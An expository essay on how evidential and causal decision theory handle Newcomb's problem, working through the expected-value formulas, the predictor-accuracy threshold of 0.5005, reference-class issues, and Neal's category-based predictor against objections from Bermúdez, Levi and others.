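# Evidential and causal decision theory when an agent's choices are accurately predicted

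## Newcomb's problem and the two ways to value a choice

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are rival accounts of how a rational agent should choose under uncertainty. Under both, the agent weights the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability and picks the act with the highest weighted average, but the theories differ on which probabilities to use. This makes no difference to the choice in most decisions, but it matters when an act is evidence of a fact it does not cause. The case philosophers have argued over most is one in which somebody has already predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction.

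### The problem and its rules

A chooser faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and she keeps whatever money she finds. Some time earlier, a predictor forecast her choice. The predictor put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The predictor has a long record of accurate forecasts of this kind, and the chooser knows it.

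| | Forecast: one-boxing (opaque box full) | Forecast: two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, invented the puzzle in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then, in 1969, published "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", the first discussion in print. Martin Gardner's 1973 column in *Scientific American* introduced the puzzle to a wider public and drew many letters. Nozick agreed to read them, and Gardner printed Nozick's response the next year in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. In that column, the predictor is a "Being", perhaps a graduate student from another planet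 who measures people's brain states to test a theory of terrestrial psychology.

The rules of Newcomb's problem matter more than the story, and writers have not always spelled them out. The statistician Neal (2026) gives a long list in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future directly. It first examines the chooser, then makes the forecast and fills the boxes, whose contents cannot change after that. The chooser starts thinking only after the boxes are filled, with as much time and paper as she wants. If she did her thinking before the forecast, it might influence the forecast, and the two theories would no longer clearly disagree. She knows the whole set-up, including how accurate the predictor is and possibly something about its methods, but not the forecast. She is free, in the ordinary sense, to change her mind.

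The problem also assumes that the chooser cares only about the money, values each extra dollar as much as the last, and plays only once, so she has no reason to build a reputation. Nozick added that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor expects her to choose at random. Neal finds this restriction unmotivated but thinks most discussions can ignore randomizing, because the usual arguments lead a chooser to prefer one act or the other and give her no reason to toss a coin.

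Neal writes R for the predictor's accuracy, the probability that the forecast is right given the choice made, and assumes that R is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. The calculations below assume that a particular chooser adopts R as her own probability, though whether a past record entitles her to do so is a difficult question.

### One set of beliefs, two sets of probabilities

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow thinks rain somewhat more likely than not. A conditional credence is a credence in one thing on the supposition that another is true. The credence in S given A, written Cr(S | A), is the credence that both hold divided by the credence that A holds:

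Cr(S | A) = Cr(S and A) / Cr(A), provided Cr(A) is above zero.

A high conditional credence need not reflect any causal link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the coin is biased towards heads, so the probability of heads on the next toss goes up, even though the first toss has no effect on the second.

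A settled state is a fact that is already fixed when the agent chooses and that she cannot causally influence. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast and the contents of the opaque box are both settled states. The agent is uncertain about them only in the way someone can be uncertain about yesterday's football results.

Suppose now that a chooser is wholly undecided, gives each act a credence of 0.5, and accepts R = 0.9. Her credences then divide as follows:

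| | Box full | Box empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She one-boxes | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| She two-boxes | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Her credence that the box is full is 0.5. Her credence that it is full given that she one-boxes is 0.45 / 0.5, or 0.9, and given that she two-boxes it is 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1. All three numbers come from the same beliefs, and a supporter of either theory could accept the whole table. But EDT evaluates one-boxing with the 0.9 and two-boxing with the 0.1, while CDT uses the 0.5 for both.

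### The evidential formula

A good reason to let the probabilities vary with the act is that an act can make an outcome more likely. A student overlooks this if she reasons that studying for an exam is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she may as well not study. A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, assigns numbers to this case. The student has a credence of 0.9 that she will pass if she studies and 0.2 that she will pass if she does not. Utility measures how much she values each outcome. If she studies, passing has a utility of 1 and failing −8. If she does not, passing has a utility of 5 and failing −2. The value of studying is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and the value of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

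EDT turns this procedure into a general rule. Let S₁ to Sₙ be the possible states of the world, exactly one of which obtains, and let u(A and S) be the utility of doing act A in state S. The evidential value of A is

V(A) = Cr(S₁ | A) × u(A and S₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ | A) × u(A and Sₙ).

The classic statement of evidential decision theory is Richard Jeffrey's 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*. Its formula weights each outcome by how likely the corresponding state is, given that the agent performs the act, and includes no causal terms.

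With R = 0.9 and utility measured in dollars, Newcomb's problem gives

V(one-box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two-box) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

So EDT recommends one-boxing, by a margin of $799,000.

### Why some philosophers wanted a causal theory

In the exam case, studying is evidence of passing because it helps to cause passing. In some medical cases, an act is evidence of an outcome without helping to cause it. When smokers turned out to have far higher cancer rates than non-smokers, tobacco companies promoted the explanation that a gene gives people both a desire to smoke and a disposition to cancer. On this false account, smoking is a symptom of the gene and correlates with cancer because the gene causes both.

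What should a person do who believes the story and enjoys smoking? The textbook chapter gives smoking a small value and avoiding cancer a much larger one. Smoking without cancer is worth 1, abstaining without cancer 0, smoking with cancer −9, and abstaining with cancer −10. The person's credence in cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she abstains. The evidential formula yields

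V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2.

The advice is to give up, and it would be exactly the same if smoking did cause cancer. Yet by her own lights she either has the gene or lacks it. Giving up cigarettes would deprive her of a pleasure and spare her a piece of bad news about her genes, without altering her chance of falling ill. (Defenders of EDT deny that the theory really gives this advice, on the ground that her desire to smoke has already told her what the smoking would tell her.)

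Cases with this structure persuaded some philosophers in the 1970s and early 1980s, including David Lewis, that the standard theory needed repair. In *Causal decision theory*, a reprint of his 1981 article, Lewis (1988) called the theory "simple, elegant, powerful, and conceptually economical", but wrote that in Newcomb problems it recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". This objection does not apply to the exam case, because letting the probabilities vary with the act does no harm when the correlation between act and state comes entirely from the act's influence on the state.

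### The causal formula

Lewis's remedy was to build the causal facts into the states. A dependency hypothesis, in his sense, is a complete account of what the agent's present acts would and would not bring about, as far as anything that matters to her is concerned. The agent is usually unsure which dependency hypothesis is true, so she spreads her credence over the candidates K₁ to Kₙ. The causal value of an act is

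U(A) = Cr(K₁) × u(A and K₁) + … + Cr(Kₙ) × u(A and Kₙ).

The causal formula uses unconditional credences as weights, where the evidential formula uses credences conditional on the act A. The causal weights are therefore the same for every act.

Two dependency hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. If the box is full, one-boxing would bring $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. If it is empty, one-boxing would bring nothing and two-boxing $1,000. Let q be the chooser's credence that the box is full. Then

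U(one-box) = q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $0 = q × $1,000,000

U(two-box) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Two-boxing has an expected value exactly $1,000 higher here, whatever the value of q. For the undecided chooser with q = 0.5, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she is nearly sure that the box is full, with q = 0.9, the values are $900,000 and $901,000, and with q = 0.1 they are $100,000 and $101,000. The difference is constant because two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column of the payoff table, which is the premise of what philosophers call the dominance argument.

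The smoker's case has the same result. If c is her credence that she will get cancer, and she holds it fixed across both acts, smoking is worth 1 − 10c and abstaining is worth −10c. Smoking is therefore worth 1 more than abstaining for every value of c.

Before Lewis gave his formula, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker had suggested, in a 1972 letter to him, replacing conditional probabilities with the probabilities of counterfactuals, statements about what would be the case if something were so. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed this suggestion in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, first published in 1978. Gibbard and Harper (1981) hold that, in weighing a major decision, it is rational to ask of each act what would happen if one performed it. So when an agent evaluates an act A, the weight on a state S is the agent's credence in "if I were to do A, S would obtain".

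In Newcomb's problem, the relevant statement is "if I were to take one box, the forecast would have been one-boxing". Her act has no influence on the forecast, so this statement is true exactly when the forecast was one-boxing, and her credence in it is q. Her credence in "if I were to take both boxes, the forecast would have been one-boxing" is also q, so two-boxing again leads by $1,000. Gibbard and Harper kept both quantities, calling V "value" and U "utility". V measures how welcome the news of an act would be, and U measures how well the act serves the agent's goals.

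The counterfactual version has a technical difficulty that partly explains why others appeared. The conditional "if I were to toss this coin, it would land heads" may be neither true nor false. The same may hold for tails, in which case the probabilities of the two conditionals need not add up to one. In 1980, Brian Skyrms avoided conditionals by separating the factors an agent may influence from those she may not, and Lewis's dependency hypotheses avoid them too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions agree wherever their background assumptions hold, and Newcomb's problem is such a case. Lewis thought causal theorists shared one idea and differed mainly in emphasis and formulation.

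### How accurate the predictor has to be

A ninety per cent record sounds impressive, and it is natural to suppose that the puzzle draws its force from the predictor's near-magical powers. The algebra gives them a much smaller part. Write M for the large prize and K for the small one (K here is an amount of money and has nothing to do with Lewis's hypotheses). The evidential values are

V(one-box) = R × M

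V(two-box) = (1 − R) × (M + K) + R × K = (1 − R) × M + K.

EDT recommends one-boxing when the first exceeds the second, that is, when 2 × R × M is greater than M + K. Dividing both sides by 2M gives the threshold:

R > 1/2 + K/(2M).

With prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, the two theories recommend different choices once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005. A predictor who guesses by tossing a fair coin gets about 5,000 of 10,000 forecasts right. One who can expect to get 5,006 right is accurate enough for the theories to disagree.

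| R | V(one-box) | V(two-box) | EDT's advice | CDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | take both | take both |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | indifferent | take both |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 | take one | take both |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | take one | take both |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | take one | take both |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the prizes. Some versions of the problem use a smaller ratio, partly because it is hard to believe that anyone values the last dollar of a million as much as the first. Neal points out that even when the large prize is only ten times the small one, any R above 0.55 is enough. Many of the *Scientific American* readers who favoured one-boxing calculated the 0.5005 figure themselves, early in the public debate. Nozick noted in the reply that Gardner printed that they were assuming utility rises in proportion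 to money, and a different utility curve would change the threshold.

In 1969 Nozick thought that high accuracy was essential. He presumed that if the predictor were right with a probability of only 0.6, everybody would take both boxes. Neal thinks he was wrong about how people would behave, and on the evidential formula anyone who took both boxes at that accuracy would give up $199,000 in expected value. Greater accuracy widens the margin by which EDT prefers one box, and makes it harder for a chooser to dismiss the predictor's record as irrelevant to her. At 90 per cent accuracy she may suspect that some oddity puts her among the one in ten people the predictor gets wrong, but at 99.99 per cent she would have to think she was one in ten thousand.

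## What a predictor's record shows about a single chooser

A chooser who puts R = 0.9 into the evidential formula makes a large assumption, because at best she knows how often the predictor has been right about other people. She needs the probability that the opaque box is full if she takes only that box. Even an excellent record may not give her this probability. It may combine results for one-boxers and two-boxers, so that a high overall score hides poor forecasts about one group, or the predictor may be much less reliable about her than about people in general.

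### Overall and conditional accuracy

Suppose that 95 per cent of choosers take both boxes, and that a predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone without examining anybody. Its overall accuracy, the share of all its forecasts that are correct, is 95 per cent. Its conditional accuracy, the share of correct forecasts among people who made a given choice, is 100 per cent for two-boxers and zero for one-boxers. The opaque box is always empty, because the predictor never forecasts one-boxing. A chooser who knows how this predictor works learns nothing about the box from her own choice. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, because $1,000 is better than nothing.

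Robert Stalnaker at first took the predictor to be more or less like this. Neal quotes him recalling that he thought almost everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be right about 90 per cent of the time by predicting two-boxing for everyone. Stalnaker admits he was wrong about what people do.

The philosopher Isaac Levi based an objection on the difference between overall and conditional accuracy. According to Neal, Levi (1978), in *Newcomb's many problems*, a reprint of a 1975 article, took "highly accurate" to mean only that the predictions are nearly always correct overall. When one choice is much more common than the other, high overall accuracy doesn't determine conditional accuracy. EDT needs the conditional figures, so Levi concluded that the problem has no determinate solution. Neal thinks it more natural to specify the conditional figures in the problem, because they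 measure the predictor's skill regardless of how many people take each option.

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, also find the problem ambiguous. They argue that the two conflicting recommendations are based on different Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another. As Neal describes their two readings, the forecast matches the choice with a stated probability in the first, and the two are probabilistically independent in the second. The lazy predictor is an example of independence. Neal objects that assuming independence removes the predictor's skill, which the puzzle requires, and that CDT does not need this assumption.

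### How much the choice has to reveal

Let a be the chooser's credence that the box is full given that she one-boxes, and b her credence that it is full given that she two-boxes. With M for the large prize and K for the small one, as before, the evidential values are

V(one-box) = a × M

V(two-box) = b × (M + K) + (1 − b) × K = b × M + K.

EDT recommends one-boxing when a × M is greater than b × M + K. Subtracting b × M from both sides and dividing by M gives

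a − b > K/M.

With prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, one-boxing has to raise the probability of a full box by more than 0.001. If the predictor is equally accurate about both choices, then a = R and b = 1 − R, and the condition becomes R > 0.5005. If its accuracy is R₁ for one-boxers and R₂ for two-boxers, then a = R₁ and b = 1 − R₂, so R₁ + R₂ must exceed 1.001. The lazy predictor has R₁ = 0 and R₂ = 1, so its total of 1 is just below the threshold.

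A fairly inaccurate predictor can pass this test. Suppose a predictor recognizes only 30 per cent of one-boxers and 75 per cent of two-boxers. It is wrong about most one-boxers, but they still find the million slightly more often than two-boxers do, 30 per cent of the time against 25. The evidential values are $300,000 for one box and $251,000 for both, so EDT recommends taking one box, while CDT recommends taking both. EDT's recommendation depends on the difference between the two groups' chances of a full box, which a single accuracy figure can conceal.

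### Reading a record of 1,000 correct forecasts

Suppose now that a predictor has made 1,000 forecasts, all of them correct, but that only 10 concerned one-boxers. The other 990 concerned two-boxers. To turn this into credences, the chooser needs a prior, meaning the credences she held before seeing the record. A simple option is the uniform prior, which treats every possible accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If she then sees s correct forecasts out of n, and regards each forecast as having the same unknown chance of success, her estimate of the accuracy should be

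(s + 1) / (n + 2).

She has to apply the formula to each group separately:

accuracy for one-boxers: (10 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 11/12, or about 0.917

accuracy for two-boxers: (990 + 1) / (990 + 2) = 991/992, or about 0.999.

If she pooled the forecasts, she would estimate the predictor's accuracy at 1001/1002, but ten cases cannot establish that it is nearly perfect about one-boxers. With the same prior, she should still think there is a one in twenty chance that its accuracy about one-boxers is below 0.76.

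The ten cases are more than enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. They give a = 11/12 and b = 1/992, a difference of about 0.916, and the evidential values are roughly $916,700 for one box and $2,000 for both. They also rule out the lazy predictor, which would have got all ten wrong. A predictor that picked out one person in a hundred at random as a one-boxer would have had a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of identifying all ten.

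If all 1,000 correct forecasts had concerned two-boxers, the record would be much weaker evidence than it looks. On the uniform prior, the predictor's expected accuracy about one-boxers would be (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or one half, and EDT would still recommend one-boxing, with an expected value of $500,000. But that estimate comes entirely from the prior, since the record includes no one-boxers. A chooser might instead have begun with even odds between a lazy predictor, who always forecasts two-boxing, and one whose accuracy about each choice was wholly unknown to her. The lazy predictor was certain to produce this record, while the other had only a 1 in 1,001 chance of doing so, so her credence that the predictor is lazy should rise to about 0.999. One-boxing is then worth about $500 and two-boxing about $1,000, so EDT advises her to take both boxes. Two people with different priors can therefore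 reasonably draw opposite practical conclusions from the same record.

The forum post *Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test* makes the predictor a PhD student at the local university who has got 1,000 forecasts right, and readers have to consider whether they would treat the record in the same way. Many would probably suspect a trick or a lopsided set of cases, which is a legitimate use of prior beliefs. Learning that the student had correctly predicted a good number of one-boxers would allay that suspicion more than learning of another thousand correctly predicted two-boxers.

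### From other people to oneself

Even perfect information about a predictor's conditional accuracy in a population does not settle how accurate it is for a particular chooser. She may be a woman, a Parisian and a chess player, and the predictor may do well with some of these groups and badly with others. She must then decide which group's figure to adopt, which philosophers of probability call the reference-class problem. A narrower group resembles her more closely but contains fewer past cases, and if she narrows it until she is its only member, there is no record at all.

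Versions of Newcomb's problem differ in how directly the predictor's record bears on the person choosing. In Mackie's *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (1977), a "Being" has been right about everyone who has played so far. In Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), the predictor has often been right about the chooser's own past choices, and about other people facing the boxes, "many of whom are similar to you". In Leslie (1991), the narrator has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often deciding at the last moment and as randomly as he could, and the predictor has been right every time. With a record like Leslie's, the chooser doesn't have to infer from other people's cases to his own. He still has to make a smaller inference, from past occasions to this one, and repeated play departs from the usual one-off problem.

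In 1981 Ellery Eells, a defender of EDT, distinguished two kinds of belief. Type-A beliefs are about a participant picked at random, and Type-B beliefs are about the particular person who is deciding. The chooser has to base her decision on Type-B beliefs, although an outside observer can rely on Type-A beliefs. The two coincide only if nothing the chooser knows about herself affects how likely the predictor is to have been right about her.

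Neal makes this an explicit condition of the problem. Let B stand for everything the chooser knows, including private facts and the progress of her own deliberation. Then it must be true that

Cr(forecast correct | she one-boxes and B) = Cr(forecast correct | she two-boxes and B) = R.

The choice must screen off everything else the chooser knows from the correctness of the forecast. This means that once we know the choice, the rest of what the chooser knows gives us no further information about whether the forecast is correct. Neal allows a small margin of error, since nobody knows a real predictor's accuracy exactly. In a 2014 book defending EDT, Arif Ahmed similarly requires that the chooser have no evidence that relevantly distinguishes her from the others who face the problem.

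An accurate record can meet the observer's condition without meeting the chooser's. Neal imagines a population in which everybody randomizes. Half the people take one box with probability 0.8, and half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart perfectly forecasts each group's more likely choice. Its forecasts are correct for 80 per cent of one-boxers and 80 per cent of two-boxers, so an observer would put R at 0.8. But someone who has decided to one-box with probability 0.8 knows which group she is in, and so already knows that the box is full. Whether she then takes one box or two gives her no further evidence about what is in it.

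The same failure occurs in a story that Viger, Hefer and Viger published in 2019, apparently to make fun of philosophers who take both boxes. Cassandra, an oracle who is right 99 per cent of the time, has interviewed two contestants. The first, a single working parent, takes one box and wins $1,000,000 while the second contestant's classmates scoff. The second is a graduate student in philosophy. Cassandra asked her only whether she studied philosophy. She takes both boxes while her friends nod in approval, and finds the opaque one empty.

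Neal points out that the student could have worked this out beforehand. She knows what Cassandra asked and, from her friends' scoffing, what philosophy students think. Her credence that the box is full should therefore be close to zero, whether she takes one box or two. The 99 per cent figure is true of Cassandra's contestants as a group, but it doesn't help her judge her own case. Given her low credence, both theories tell her to take the $1,000, as almost everyone agrees she should if both boxes were transparent.

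Neal then tries to repair the story by supposing that the student has just begun her degree after a career in military intelligence and has never heard her classmates' views. If she thinks of herself as a typical philosophy student, her choice is evidence of how such students choose, and therefore of what Cassandra forecast. But she may well think her career makes her atypical. Cassandra could be right about 99 per cent of philosophy students without any skill at predicting the few who used to be intelligence officers.

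### A predictor that sorts people into categories

Cassandra's method suggests how someone could build a predictor without any mysterious powers. Groups of people differ, on average, in almost everything anyone has measured, and Neal sees no reason why one-boxing should be an exception. His predictor groups participants by ordinary attributes, such as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course. It estimates what share of each group would take one box and uses that estimate to predict what each member will do.

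In his example, four fifths of the population belong to group 1, where 5 per cent would one-box, and one fifth belong to group 2, where 55 per cent would. In a population of 1,000, the numbers are as follows.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would take one box | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Would take both | 760 | 90 | 850 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

A predictor that forecasts the majority choice in each group is right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers, or 73.3 per cent, and 760 of the 850 two-boxers, or 89.4 per cent. The standard problem requires these two figures to be equal, so the predictor has to randomize. It forecasts one-boxing for everyone in group 2 and for a random 13.9 per cent of group 1. It is then wrong about some of the two-boxers in group 1 but right about a few of the one-boxers there, and its accuracy is 77.0 per cent for both choices, the highest equal figure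 possible with these groups.

| Predictor's rule | Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast two-boxing for everyone | 0% | 100% | 85% |
| Forecast each group's majority choice | 73.3% | 89.4% | 87% |
| Neal's rule with randomizing | 77.0% | 77.0% | 77.0% |

Neal's predictor has the lowest overall accuracy of the three, below the lazy predictor. But Neal's predictor is still far above 0.5005, the accuracy above which EDT and CDT disagree, while the lazy predictor's predictions carry no information.

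It is hard to find out how each group behaves, because people's answers to a hypothetical question may differ from what they would do with real money. Neal therefore has the predictor deceive a sample of people. It tells them that they face a real Newcomb problem, shows them faked evidence that it predicts with a particular accuracy, and watches what they do. If their behaviour would not allow that accuracy, it tries a lower figure on a new sample, and repeats this until it can achieve the accuracy it claims. The real game can then begin, and once genuine results have built up, later participants have good evidence for their true belief about the predictor's accuracy.

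This search may fail. Neal concedes that people told the predictor's accuracy is 0.7 might behave in a way that allows an accuracy of only 0.65, that telling people 0.65 might allow only 0.6, and so on down to chance. He thinks this is unlikely, since he sees little reason for people to become harder to predict when they believe the predictor is less accurate. Finer sorting is also difficult in practice, because twenty yes-or-no attributes give more than a million groups, too many to study one by one. The predictor would need a statistical model that assumes the attributes combine in fairly simple ways.

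### What a participant should believe about it

Whether the predictor's accuracy applies to a particular participant depends on what she knows about the method. Suppose she knows everything in the two-group example except which group she belongs to, perhaps because the predictor sorts people by a gene variant. She should regard herself as a random member of the thousand. If she takes one box, she is one of the 150 one-boxers, 77 per cent of whom find a full box. If she takes both, she is one of the 850 two-boxers, 77 per cent of whom find it empty. The predictor's 77 per cent accuracy across the population is therefore also the probability that it predicted her choice correctly, given what she knows, and Neal's condition holds exactly.

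At the other extreme, she may know both her group and the predictor's rule for it. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing for a fraction p of her group, her credence that the box is full should be p whatever she does, so the two theories no longer conflict. The philosophy student is in this position, with p near zero.

The less obvious cases lie between these. Suppose that there are two groups of equal size, that R is 0.7, and that she knows her own group but not how people in either group tend to choose. An accuracy of 0.7 is possible only if the predictor forecasts one-boxing for at least 70 per cent of one group and at most 30 per cent of the other, but she doesn't know which of these is hers. When she finds herself taking one box, she has a sample of one from her own group, which makes it more likely that the predictor usually forecasts one-boxing for that group. Using a uniform prior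 for each group's share of one-boxers, Neal calculates that she should then assign a probability of 0.7 to the forecast being correct. This makes sense intuitively, because knowing which group is hers cannot help her judge the forecast if nothing she knows distinguishes that group from the other.

When the groups differ in a way she knows about, her figure differs from R. The table gives some of Neal's results for two groups and R = 0.7. The last column shows a − b, which is how much one-boxing raises her credence that the box is full.

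| What she knows besides R | Forecast correct, given one-boxing | Forecast correct, given two-boxing | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole method, but not her own group | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| Her own group, which is half the population | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| Her own group, which is a fifth of the population | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.262 |
| The same, and she expects one-boxing to be rarer in the larger group | 0.769 | 0.287 | 0.056 |
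| Her own group and the rule for it | p | 1 − p | 0 |

In the fourth row, the participant begins with rough expectations that 28 per cent of the larger group and 40 per cent of her own would take one box. An accurate predictor has to forecast one-boxing for some people, and members of her group are more likely to be among them, so she thinks the box is probably full even if she takes both. Neal rightly counts this as a failure of his condition. But her probability that the box is full is still 0.056 higher if she takes only one, which is 56 times the difference EDT needs to recommend one-boxing with the standard prizes. The condition is therefore stricter than the conflict between the theories requires, and the theories can still conflict for a chooser who doubts that R applies to her. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, the required difference would be 0.1, and EDT would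 agree with CDT that she should take both boxes.

Real people also know many things about themselves that such a predictor has not recorded. Neal models this by giving the participant a private trait, such as having read Nozick's paper or having developed a headache while deliberating. If half the population shares the trait, her credence that the forecast is correct stays at 0.7. If only a fifth shares it, her credence falls to about 0.56. He regards private knowledge as the biggest threat to his condition. Thoughts that arise during deliberation are a difficult case. Someone who thinks of an argument for taking both boxes that seems clever and unusual may doubt that a predictor working from her height and education foresaw it. The predictor can reduce such doubts by keeping its categories secret, or by using narrow ones in which apparently unusual people may be common.

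Ignorance can even turn the lazy predictor into an informative one. In what Neal calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody and bases it on what most people do. The participant learns only that the share of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R. If she thinks the two equally likely, and regards herself as typical, then

Cr(full | she one-boxes) = 0.5 × R / (0.5 × R + 0.5 × (1 − R)) = R.

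With R = 0.95, taking one box should raise her credence that the box is full from 0.5 to 0.95. An observer who knows the true share would see that the forecast is right about everyone who makes one choice and wrong about everyone who makes the other. Levi's example shows that a chooser can learn nothing from an impressive record, but here even a forecast that ignores individual differences is, from her perspective, strongly correlated with her act. The two cases differ in what the chooser knows about the population.

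### Doubts that such cases can exist

Several philosophers have denied that anyone could face Newcomb's problem. Mackie, writing about a highly accurate predictor, concluded that no conceivable situation satisfies everything we naturally read into the story. Ahmed calls even a version with a 90 per cent accurate predictor science fiction that no real person will face. José Luis Bermúdez, in a 2018 essay, is less sure that Mackie has covered every possibility, but he sees little point in inventing more elaborate explanations of a mysterious being's powers and looks at cases from ordinary life instead.

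thiagovscoelho (2025), in *Against Newcomb*, sets out the five features that Bermúdez requires. One act must be better than the other in each state of the world. The worse act must nevertheless do better in its favourable state than the better act does in its unfavourable one, as $1,000,000 beats $1,000. The states must be causally independent of the acts but probabilistically dependent on them, and EDT and CDT must give opposite advice. Bermúdez thinks that real cases fail on the probabilities. As Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, explains the argument, a chooser in a realistic case can gather all the readily available information about the forecast before she decides. Her act then adds no further news, and EDT gives the same advice as CDT.

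Voting is one disputed case. Some people may take their own vote as evidence of how like-minded people will vote, though it has almost no chance of changing the result. Ahmed cites a study of the 1992 Canadian referendum in which students who planned to vote Yes expected a higher Yes vote than students who planned to vote No. Bermúdez replies that students may have planned to vote Yes because they expected Yes to win. The correlation therefore does not show that anyone treated their own vote as evidence. Gallow adds that Bermúdez accepts that people face choices like these and denies only that they are Newcomb problems, which he defines as cases where the two theories conflict.

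Bermúdez ends with a challenge to fully describe a decision problem that meets his conditions and to explain convincingly how a rational person could come to have the required conditional probabilities. Neal offers the category predictor as an answer, and it meets much of this challenge. It needs only present technology, and the probabilities arise because the participant does not know how people like her choose and her own choice is a small piece of evidence about them. However, Neal's figures come from models with two or three groups and priors that he selected, and no experiment has tested them. He considers whether anyone could stage a valid Newcomb problem an empirical question that is unlikely to be settled, and says his argument needs only a case that we can easily imagine.

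Neal and Bermúdez agree that a participant who knows her category and the predictor's rule learns nothing new from her choice. They disagree about how close an ordinary person would come to that position. Bermúdez's assumption that she would come close is plausible when the method is as transparent as Cassandra's. It looks much less safe when the categories are secret and the attributes unfamiliar, because EDT would recommend the same choice as CDT at the standard prizes only if her information shrank the difference between a and b to a thousandth or less.

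thiagovscoelho objects to the very idea of knowing that a forecast will probably match one's act before one knows the act. Such knowledge, the argument runs, would have to rest on some mechanism that links the causes of the forecast to the causes of the act. If the mechanism settles the act regardless of deliberation, there is no decision to make. If deliberation can still change the act, the chooser loses her grounds for thinking that the forecast will match it. The second half of this dilemma does not hold for the category predictor. All 1,000 people in Neal's example can deliberate as long as they like, and the forecast is still right about 77 per cent of them, because the figures describe how such people choose after deliberating. A participant who knows this and does not know her group has good grounds for expecting a match, and she loses them only if she finds out something about herself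 that bears on how well the predictor does with people like her.

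## Whether the predictor's probability is a credence about a settled state

So far the chooser has known only the predictor's record. Suppose she is now also told that the predictor thought her 90 per cent likely to one-box, or that the opaque box is full with probability 0.9. She can use 0.9 as the probability that the box is full, whichever act she is considering, only if the figure is a probability about the box and her choice would give her no further evidence about the box once she knows the figure. Unless both conditions hold, the fact that the forecast and the box are already settled does not show that EDT must join CDT in advising her to take both boxes.

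### The forecast, the box and the hit rate

Let f be the predictor's probability, at the time of the forecast, that she will one-box, which is a future act. As before, q is her own credence about a settled state, namely that the box is full. The hit rate R is the predictor's conditional accuracy, which measures how well its forecasts match acts.

What f implies about q depends on the rule for filling the box. Suppose the predictor forecasts whichever act it thinks more likely. Then f = 0.6 and f = 0.99 both lead to a full box, and a chooser who knows the rule and learns that f was 0.6 should be certain that the million is there. If the predictor instead runs a lottery that puts the million in the box with chance f, a chooser who knows this and learns that f was 0.6 should have a credence of 0.6. Either way, the predictor knows what it put in the box, so a probability of 0.9 that the box is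 full must be either the credence of someone who has not looked or a chance that existed before the box was filled.

We also can't infer R from f. Suppose the predictor is well calibrated, so that 60 per cent of the people to whom it gives f = 0.6 one-box. If it forecasts the more likely act, one-boxing, it is right about every one-boxer in this group and wrong about every two-boxer, just like the lazy predictor who makes the same forecast for everybody.

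The hit rate and q also differ. If c is her credence that she will one-box, and R applies to her, then

q = R × c + (1 − R) × (1 − c).

With R = 0.9, this makes q equal to 0.5 when c is 0.5, and 0.74 when c is 0.8.

| Number | What it is about | Place in CDT | Place in EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | what she will do | evidence about q | evidence about the box, given each act |
| q | whether the box is full | the weight for both acts | the weight only if her choice adds nothing |
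| R | whether forecasts match choices | may help to fix q | supplies the weights, R and 1 − R |

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes the causal calculation with a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Its causal agent, Carl, imagines setting his act to one-boxing and revises only his beliefs about the act's effects. Whether the box is full is not one of those effects, so his probability that it is full does not change. He gets the same probability when he imagines two-boxing.

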